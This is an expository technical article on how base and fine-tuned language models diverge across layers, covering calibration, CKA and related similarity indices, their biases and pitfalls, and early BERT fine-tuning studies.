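# Layer-by-layer similarity and divergence between base and fine-tuned language models

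## Base models, fine-tuned models and the question of depth

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers usually train it further before offering it to the public, using example conversations, human preferences or problems with checkable answers. The result is a fine-tuned model, a category that includes chat models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights and keeps its architecture, so researchers can run both on the same text, compare them layer by layer, and look for the point in the network where they diverge. This comparison is especially useful for understanding confidence, because chat models tend to give their answers higher probabilities than their base models do, often higher than their accuracy warrants.

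### One token through the network

A tokenizer splits a prompt such as "The capital of Australia is" into tokens, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. The network then keeps one vector per token, called the token's hidden state, and passes all of these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that appears throughout this literature, has 32 layers.

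Each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, though never on later ones, so that the vector for "is" comes to carry information about capitals and Australia. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step as

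$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and each $\Delta$ is what one part of the layer adds. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer it contains the original embedding plus every update that any layer made along the way.

Only the vector at the last position decides the next token. A final normalisation brings it to a standard scale. The unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary (often 100,000 rows or more), then turns it into one score per token, the logit. Softmax converts logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

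$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while multiplying every logit by 2 widens the gaps and makes the leading token more probable. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" were the only possible tokens, a lead of 0.85 logits would give "Canberra" a probability of 70%, and a lead of 2.94 would give it 95%. The software picks a token from the resulting distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again.

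Models differ in how many layers they have, so comparisons across models usually use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.5.

### From base model to fine-tuned model

A base model continues text, whether or not the continuation answers a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the largest Llama 3.1 base model, prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model has the fact and supplies George W. Bush, but it has not learned to stop after the answer, so it continues with Jeb Bush's governorship of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and a description of the calendar for 2009.

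Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in teaching a base model to follow instructions. It trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes its loss as the same next-token loss used to train the base model. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which about a thousand curated examples were enough to make a base model a capable instruction-follower.

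Preference training comes next in most recipes. People, or other models, compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more probable. The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons and then adjusts the language model to score well on it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the standard objective:

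$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ scores response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises the model $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a reward model.

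The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking whether the final number in a mathematics solution is right. Both this method and RLHF are forms of RL fine-tuning, meaning further training that raises the probability of responses that score well on a reward. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented model family that includes a reasoning model and a chat model, both made by applying SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in turn. It also reports reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

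These objectives affect a model's uncertainty differently. Next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, so overconfidence increases the loss. Suppose instead that a reward depends only on whether the answer is right, and that answer A has a 70% chance of being right and B has a 30% chance. A model that gives A with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$, so the reward favours always answering A over answering A 70% of the time. A KL penalty, if the training recipe includes one, counteracts this effect.

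Fine-tuning also introduces a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These tokens complicate any comparison because a base model has had little or no training on them. An experimenter can give both models identical plain text, which isn't the format the chat model was fine-tuned on, or give each model its own format, which makes the inputs differ.

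Comparing hidden states across two networks makes little sense if each network uses its own coordinates, as networks with separate origins do. Their coordinates can differ because two units in a hidden layer can be swapped, and the weights adjusted to match, without changing what the network computes. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), a paper on merging models, describes this symmetry and therefore aligns independently trained networks before merging them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the alignment to rotations and other transformations to connect separately trained copies of GPT-2.

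A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base, and its weights generally stay close to their starting values. The axes of its hidden states also seem to stay the same. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on base and instruction-tuned pairs from five model families. Zhou used half the prompts to fit the rotation that best maps one model's hidden states onto the other's, then repeated a layer-swapping measurement on the rest. The measurement was 1.609 logits without the rotation and 1.615 with it, so a general drift of the axes cannot have distorted it much.

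*Gemma Scope* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions for reconstructing hidden states, on a base model and applied them to its chat version. Replacing the chat model's hidden states with these reconstructions harmed its predictions only slightly more than using reconstructions from autoencoders trained on the chat model itself. The reconstructions were less accurate than this result suggests. The paper speculates that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing directions and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. The base and chat models therefore share coordinates to a good approximation, but not exactly.

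### Credence and calibration

Belief can be full or graded. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Sophia fully believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria. She also believes this more strongly than she believes that Vienna has more people than Budapest, which is a difference in credence, or degree of belief in a proposition.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual ways of measuring credences may not track them even if they exist. Researchers can ask a model how sure it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, ask it a hundred times who directed the film and count how often it names him, or show it the claim and read off the probability of the token "True". These methods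 can disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) observes that token probabilities, which look like the most direct of these measures, concern the next token and not the strength of a belief. Suppose a base model completes the Australian prompt with "Canberra" at 70%, "Sydney" at 15%, and words such as "located" or "a" at the remaining 15%. The probability on those other words reflects uncertainty about how the sentence will continue, not about which city is the capital. Between the two cities alone, Canberra's share is 82%. Multiple-choice questions reduce this problem because the experimenter can compare only the probabilities of the answer letters.

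A modest notion of credence is enough for comparing base and fine-tuned models. It requires only that the hidden states carry a graded signal of how likely a proposition is to be true, and that the model's answers depend on that signal. It does not require any claim about minds.

Calibration is easier to pin down, because it concerns only outputs and outcomes. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins, weighting each by its size:

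$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Say a model answers 1,000 questions. In 600 cases, its confidence averages 95% and it is right 80% of the time. In the other 400, its confidence averages 55% and it is right 50% of the time. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins and does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have a perfect ECE of zero, but those confidences would not help a user decide which answers to trust. For that reason, researchers often also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, inflating all confidences while keeping their order can make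 the ECE much worse without changing the AUROC.

Fine-tuned models are usually worse calibrated than their base models, and the error is mostly overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found higher expected calibration error (ECE) after instruction tuning in all six pairs of base and fine-tuned models it tested. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same in all five of its pairs.

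### Where the two models part

In the Canberra example, the base model might give Canberra 70% where the chat model gives it 95%. Fine-tuning may have changed the assessment, so that the signal inside the network favours Canberra over Sydney more strongly. Or the assessment may be the same, and only the last step, from assessment to output, may have changed. In a two-way contest, multiplying both logits by about 3.5 would raise 70% to 95% without any new information about Australia. The chat model may also have stopped expecting words like "located", which is another change in the output step. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asks the general question of whether further training changes what a model represents or how it reads that representation out into an answer. The two percentages are compatible with either, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

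The residual stream gives the inside a convenient structure. Because every layer adds to a running sum, the difference between the fine-tuned model F and the base model B after layer $\ell$ is itself a sum:

$$h^{F}_\ell - h^{B}_\ell = \left(h^{F}_0 - h^{B}_0\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\Delta^{F}_k - \Delta^{B}_k\right)$$

where $\Delta_k$ is everything layer $k$ adds. The first bracket is the difference in embeddings, if fine-tuning touched those at all. Plotting the size of the total difference against relative depth gives a depth profile, and two shapes of profile matter most. In late divergence the two models agree through most layers and part only near the output. In distributed divergence many layers contribute, and the difference builds up across the network.

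Real profiles fall between these, and researchers don't agree on where "late" begins. Zhao and colleagues put the sensitive region in roughly the last fifth of the network, Huang and colleagues start theirs at a relative depth of 0.85, and Zhou calls everything above about 0.6 the late stack. A change at 0.7 is therefore late only by Zhou's boundary.

A layer may update the hidden state differently in the two models because fine-tuning changed that layer's weights, or because its weights are unchanged but it receives a different input from the layers below. Hidden states alone do not distinguish these cases, which is one reason researchers use several methods. Similarity indices, most commonly centred kernel alignment (CKA), measure how similarly the same layer in the two models arranges a set of inputs. Relative weight change divides the size of the change fine-tuning made to a layer's weights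 by the size of the original weights. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate hidden state to show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer, and the tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. Layer swapping joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other and records what the hybrid predicts.

All four need the weights of both checkpoints (saved versions of a model). A commercial interface returns only text and perhaps a few output probabilities, and developers who sell access to a chat model seldom release its base. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo, mostly at 1 to 32 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot check whether the largest proprietary models behave the same way. A few developers also publish a checkpoint after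 each stage of fine-tuning. Laubrock had two models with such checkpoints and could therefore examine at which stage a change appeared as well as at which depth.

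## How CKA and related indices compare two layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the most common similarity index, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the layers of the two models arrange the inputs in the same way. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing neural networks. CKA compares how the two layers relate inputs to one another, rather than directly comparing a hidden state with its counterpart in the other model. For example, if the base model places a question about Canberra close to one about Ottawa and far from a recipe, CKA is high when the fine-tuned model does the same.

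### Linear CKA step by step

An experimenter first picks $n$ prompts and a layer, then runs the prompts through the base model and keeps one hidden state per prompt from that layer, for example the one at the last token. These hidden states form the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in a hidden state. Running the same prompts in the same order through the fine-tuned model gives a second matrix, $Y$.

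The next step is centring, which subtracts each column's mean from that column. Anything that all the prompts have in common drops out here.

Multiplying each centred matrix by its own transpose then gives two $n \times n$ Gram matrices, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the centred hidden states for prompts $i$ and $j$. It is large and positive if the two lie in the same direction from the mean, negative if they lie in opposite directions, and near zero if their directions are unrelated.

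The score is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, with each read as one long list of numbers:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The two forms are equal, but the second takes less computation when there are more prompts than dimensions. Papers often write the numerator as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), originally a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. "Linear" refers to the plain dot product in the Gram matrices. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a nonlinear alternative, which gave similar results in most of their experiments, and later work has mostly used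 the linear version.

Several kinds of change leave CKA at exactly 1. Rotating all the hidden states together, reflecting them or reordering their dimensions preserves every dot product. Multiplying them all by the same positive number rescales the Gram matrix, but CKA's division cancels the scaling. Adding the same vector to every hidden state has no effect because centring removes it.

The CKA score is designed to change when some directions are stretched more than others. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, ignores every invertible linear map, including any reversible stretching or shearing. Kornblith and colleagues proved that an index with this property gives the same result for all full-rank representations when there are at least as many dimensions as inputs. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, such an index would give every pair of layers the same score. Kornblith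 and colleagues also argued that the relative size of directions carries information, since networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components (the directions along which hidden states vary most).

### Measures that use the shared coordinates

Ignoring rotation is necessary when comparing networks trained separately, but a fine-tuned model has nearly the same axes as its base. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared the weights of corresponding layers in base and instruction-tuned models and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 in all eight configurations tested. Dimension 500 of the base model can therefore be compared with dimension 500 of the fine-tuned model.

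Zhao and colleagues do this with two simple measures. Cosine similarity takes each input's hidden state in the base model, $h_i^B$, and in the fine-tuned model, $h_i^F$, and averages the cosine of the angle between them. Mean shift is the distance between the two models' average hidden states, $\mu^B$ and $\mu^F$:

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_i^B\cdot h_i^F}{\lVert h_i^B\rVert\,\lVert h_i^F\rVert}, \qquad \text{mean shift} = \lVert \mu^F-\mu^B\rVert$$

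Mean shift measures the constant displacement that CKA discards, but it does so in raw units, so a layer whose hidden states have larger norms will show a larger shift for the same proportional change. Dividing the shift by the typical hidden-state norm at that layer would make layers comparable.

Neither measure makes sense for unrelated models, because merely renumbering one network's dimensions would change both scores. If the two models have different widths, neither score can be computed.

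CKA is widely usable because rotating the hidden states doesn't change it, but this invariance is a drawback when comparing a base model with its descendant. The fine-tuned model's later layers have nearly their old weights, so they still depend on the old directions. A rotation could therefore alter everything downstream while CKA stayed at 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, states the general rule that a measure can distinguish two representations only if they are not equivalent under its invariances.

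Procrustes distance also ignores rotation, but it works on the hidden states themselves. It rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains. For centred matrices, the squared distance is

$$d^2(X,Y) = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If both matrices have first been scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, the result lies between 0 and 2. As *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) notes, the method requires both systems to have the same number of dimensions, which can force a researcher comparing different architectures to project them down first. A base model and its descendant already match.

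### How a small signal can change unnoticed

In an example with four prompts and a two-dimensional layer, the base model's centred features are (10, 10, −10, −10) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Fine-tuning leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into (1, −1, −1, 1). The old and new versions of the second feature have a dot product of zero, so neither gives any linear information about the other.

The matrix $X^\top X$ has 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and so does $Y^\top Y$. The only nonzero entry in $Y^\top X$ is the 400 from the first feature. CKA is then

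$$\frac{400^2}{400^2+4^2} = \frac{160{,}000}{160{,}016} = 0.9999$$

Suppose the second feature had been a truth signal, positive for the true statements (prompts 1 and 3) and negative for the false ones. Fine-tuning would have erased this signal from the layer, so no linear readout of the new hidden states could recover it, but CKA would have fallen by only one part in ten thousand.

The table gives the scores for this change and three others to the same base model. Procrustes distance is the squared distance after scaling.

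| Change made by fine-tuning | CKA | Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | Mean cosine similarity | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second feature becomes unrelated to its old values | 0.9999 | 0.020 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Second feature triples in size | 0.997 | 0.037 | 0.982 | 0 |
| The two features swap places | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second feature rises by 5 for every prompt | 1 | 0 | 0.896 | 5 |

No measure clearly detects the first change. Tripling the second feature preserves all its information but lowers CKA about thirty times as much as scrambling it does. A fine-tuned model that only amplified an existing confidence signal could therefore look more altered than one that destroyed the signal.

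CKA weights each direction by its variance. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write the score in terms of principal components:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Each $\lambda$ is the variance that a component explains, and each $u$ is the component's pattern of values across the inputs. CKA multiplies the variances of the two layers' components, so a matching component is weighted by the square of its variance. The second feature in the example has about 1% of the total variance, so losing it lowers CKA by about 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. The Procrustes distance of 0.020 is 1% of its maximum, in line with the feature's share of the variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores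 Between Models and Brains* (2024) attributes the gap between CKA and Procrustes-type measures to CKA's squaring of the variances.

The same weakness shows up in trained language models. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer, starting with the smallest. They tracked how well a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states, could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted the damage as detected once a measure's score exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when probe accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance reached it after they had deleted about 85%,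 when accuracy was 70%.

That threshold is lenient for a fine-tuned model, which starts from its base's weights and so has no difference between seeds to exceed. A researcher could reasonably treat a much smaller drop in CKA as real. The order of the measures would still hold, and a middle-layer CKA of 0.99 could still occur alongside the complete loss of a low-variance truth or confidence signal. Ruling out that loss requires testing the signal directly.

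### Few inputs and many dimensions

CKA can also be high when two layers have nothing in common. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two independent matrices of random numbers, each with 200 rows for inputs and 8,192 columns for dimensions.

CKA can be high even for two layers with random, unrelated activations because of the diagonals of their Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself, which is positive and grows with the number of dimensions. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries are small by comparison. The diagonal therefore dominates both Gram matrices, making them similar and raising the CKA score.

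Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the expected score between random matrices. When both have $d$ dimensions, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{d}{d+n+1}$$

For 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, this gives 0.976, which matches the simulation. For 4,096 dimensions, it gives 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and still gives 0.29 with 10,000.

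Debiased CKA removes the effect by replacing HSIC with an estimator that leaves out each input's comparison with itself. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the sums of their $i$-th rows, and let $A$ and $B$ be the sums of all their entries:

$$\text{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}-\frac{2\sum_i a_i b_i}{n-2}+\frac{AB}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

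The first term compares the off-diagonal entries, and the other two provide the centring. Dividing the result by the square root of the product of the two self-comparisons, as before, gives debiased CKA, which can range from −1 to 1. It was 0.001 for the random matrices.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so even debiased estimates keep some bias. They analyse a related unnormalised measure, the distance between the two centred Gram structures, whose square can be estimated without bias. The distance itself, unlike its square or CKA, obeys the triangle inequality. For a model with published checkpoints after each training stage, the distance from base to final model therefore cannot exceed the sum of the distances between successive stages. Unlike CKA, however, the distance treats uniform scaling as a difference.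 Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the error by bootstrapping (recomputing the score on random resamples of the data), but they warn that this becomes unreliable when the true distance is close to zero, as it may well be at many layers of a base model and its descendant.

Real hidden states spread their variance much less evenly than random numbers do, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it can still distort a depth profile. A layer whose hidden states occupy more directions gets a larger boost from its diagonal, so ordinary CKA can rise or fall between layers even if the underlying similarity stays the same. Murphy and colleagues recommend two controls: replacing one matrix with random numbers, and shuffling the rows of one matrix so that its inputs no longer match the other's. In their comparison of image networks with brain recordings, shuffling barely lowered ordinary CKA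 but brought debiased CKA to zero.

### Related and unrelated models at layer 18

A corrected estimate still needs a reference value for comparison. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested whether CKA could be used for fingerprinting, which means identifying the model that a suspect model descends from. They ran 200 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark through the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and three Qwen models. They compared the last token's hidden state at layer 18 for every pair.

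| Pairs compared | Ordinary CKA, average | Debiased CKA, average |
|---|---|---|
| Base and instruction-tuned versions of one model | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| All other pairs | 0.718 | 0.646 |

Debiasing widened the gap between the averages from 0.125 to 0.155, but the two groups still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which counted as unrelated in the study.

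Models with no shared ancestry already score about 0.65 on the same prompts, so a score of 0.80 between a base model and its descendant doesn't mean that fine-tuning preserved 80% of anything. The same layer number can also fall at different relative depths in different models. Layer 18 is at a relative depth of 0.56 in a 32-layer network and 0.64 in a 28-layer one.

Researchers disagree about where this similarity between unrelated models comes from. When Tang and colleagues reset seven base models to random weights, the average debiased CKA between them fell from 0.69 to 0.46, which suggests that training is a source of the similarity. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found the reverse, with an average CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised models and 0.612 between trained ones. They used the ordinary CKA formula, which is not debiased, on at most 800 problems,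 so finite-sample bias may explain part of the disagreement, but the two studies also used different models and prompts.

Usama and Chang also grouped their middle-layer comparisons by whether the two models gave the same answer. Comparisons in which the models disagreed had a higher average CKA (0.951) than those in which they agreed (0.906). These were instruction-tuned models from different families, so the result may not carry over to a base model and its fine-tuned version, but it shows that a high CKA does not guarantee similar outputs. Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two models' outputs differ, their hidden states must differ at some layer unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. They add that models with matching outputs may have quite different hidden states.

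### Outlier dimensions and outlier inputs

In many transformers, a few dimensions take values far larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four early models and found that one to five such dimensions dominated cosine similarity in the later layers. In the final layer of XLNet, one dimension averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.08. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the remaining dimensions explained under 5% of the variation in the original cosine similarities. The dominant dimensions tracked a token's position and whether it was punctuation. Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero and found that those dominating cosine similarity did not dominate the model's predictions to the same degree.

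Newer models vary widely in this respect. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, report values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the Qwen2.5 models, a few principal components explain more than 90% of the variance in the middle layers, and the variance spreads out again only in the very last layers. Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2 compress more gradually.

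This pattern could be mistaken for late divergence. In a Qwen2.5 model, CKA may stay near 1 through the middle layers because fine-tuning did not change the outliers, then fall near the output because the outliers no longer mask differences in the other dimensions. This could happen even if fine-tuning changed those dimensions equally at every depth. This explanation is less likely for a late drop in OLMo 2 or Llama.

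Debiasing does not help here, because the large components are real features of the data. *Geometric Stability* (2026) shows this with an artificial representation whose variance falls off steeply from one component to the next. Deleting only the largest component lowered CKA with the original to 0.273 and debiased CKA to 0.262. Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity score, did somewhat better at 0.389.

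Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy is to standardise, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the four-prompt example, this gives both features equal weight and lowers CKA from 0.9999 to 0.5. When comparing a base model with its descendant, it would be sensible to divide both by the base model's standard deviations, because scaling each model separately would hide any dimension that fine-tuning had amplified. Standardising also gives more weight to dimensions that contain little except noise. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that enough irrelevant noise can lower CKA between two otherwise identical representations. It is therefore safer to report scores both with and without standardisation.

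Individual inputs can also dominate CKA. Nguyen and colleagues found that large image networks had long runs of layers with almost identical CKA patterns, and traced these to a small group of images that shared a feature such as background colour. Excluding the most dominant 10% of images removed the pattern in all three networks they examined, and excluding 1% was enough in one of them.

### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

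Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, explain this sensitivity with a theorem. Copy a centred set of hidden states $X$, leave a fraction $\rho$ of the points (the subset $S$) where they are, and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mathbb E_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb E_{x\in X}\left[\lVert x\rVert^2\right]}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

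where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components. If $S$ is a single point among 10,000, the first factor is about 0.0001, so separating that one point from the rest can bring CKA close to zero. The next layer would not notice the move if its weights were orthogonal to the direction.

They confirmed the effect on an image classifier. In its last hidden layer, they shifted the representations of one subset of images in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA fell towards zero, even though the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and shifted representations with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained the network to produce CKA scores of their choosing between its layers. Minimising the similarity between all layers lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 85.4%, and they could make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot with little loss of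 accuracy.

Davari and colleagues accept that these transformations will never arise in many applications, and ordinary fine-tuning does not optimise for a CKA score. But it might plausibly move the representations of a subset of inputs. If a chat model learned to shift its hidden states in one direction for every prompt it should refuse, CKA on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts could drop sharply even though the hidden states for the harmless prompts stayed where they were. A second CKA score, computed on the harmless prompts alone, would reveal this.

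### Tokens, pooling and the number of inputs

The choice of hidden states can matter as much as the choice of index. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens in each input, a step called mean pooling, and computed ordinary CKA on 1,000 such averages. Pooling dilutes local changes. If fine-tuning changes only the last token's hidden state in a 100-token prompt, the average changes by only a hundredth as much. This is a serious problem for a study of confidence, because the model computes the probabilities of its answer from the last position.

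Tang and colleagues used only the last token. Their average for related pairs was 0.801 at layer 18, far below the 0.98 or more that Zhao and colleagues report for most layers of OLMo 2 32B. Pooling is one possible reason for the gap, but the two studies also used different models, training stages, prompts, sample sizes and estimators, so their results do not conflict.

If a score uses only the last token and every prompt ends in the same token, that token's embedding is identical for all inputs, so centring reduces it to zero and leaves nothing to compare. This probably explains the CKA of 0.000 that Usama and Chang report at the embedding layer. In the first few layers, a last-token score may depend mostly on how much information attention has already brought in from earlier tokens.

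A third option is to give every token its own row, as *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) does to compare base and fine-tuned models. This avoids averaging and supplies many more rows, but neighbouring tokens in a prompt resemble each other, so 100 prompts of 100 tokens contain much less information than 10,000 separate prompts. Outliers linked to position or punctuation also keep their full effect because they aren't averaged with other tokens. Both models must see the same tokens for the rows to correspond, which a chat template can prevent. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) handled a similar mismatch between a model's fast and slow modes of answering by computing CKA only on the tokens of the question, not the instructions.

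*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models needed about 10,000 images to stabilise, and a version that emphasised close neighbours needed 30,000. These image counts may not transfer to text, but the language-model studies here used only 200 to 1,000 inputs. Nguyen and colleagues average the unbiased HSIC over batches of 256, which gives the same value as one large batch, so larger samples need not strain a computer's memory.

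A careful report of a CKA comparison specifies the two checkpoints, the source and number of prompts, the exact text each model received, the token positions and any pooling. It also specifies whether the score is debiased, whether the hidden states were standardised, and the number of dimensions and inputs. It should include a shuffled control to mark the bottom of the scale and a pair of unrelated models, run on the same prompts, to show how much similarity arises without shared weights. Davari and colleagues advise using several measures and stating which notion of similarity each one captures. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, cosine similarity and mean shift are the obvious additions because they detect the rotations and constant displacements that CKA ignores.

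## Where hidden states of base and fine-tuned models differ

The similarity between the hidden states of base and fine-tuned models usually stays high through most of the network and drops near the output. Researchers first saw this pattern in models fine-tuned for a single task, several years before chat models became common.

### Task fine-tuning in BERT and its relatives

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared 12-layer BERT with three versions, each given a new output layer and fine-tuned on labelled examples for a different task. They measured similarity with a relative of CKA that correlates the two models' pairwise cosine similarities. In the version tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, even the second-to-last layer kept a similarity of 0.84 to the original. The version tuned for reading comprehension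 matched the original through layer 7, after which its similarity dropped steeply. The version tuned for grammatical parsing began to change earlier, at layers 4 and 5. In the two versions tested on both kinds of text, the changes were much larger on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences.

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, found that the later layers of fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models did not resemble any layer of the original models. Discarding the top four layers of a RoBERTa model tuned on Yelp reviews lowered its score only from 96.1 to 95.5. Doing the same to ELECTRA, which has a different pretraining objective, ruined its performance. The change was limited even in BERT's upper layers, where *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports a correlation above 0.5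 between the original and fine-tuned geometry.

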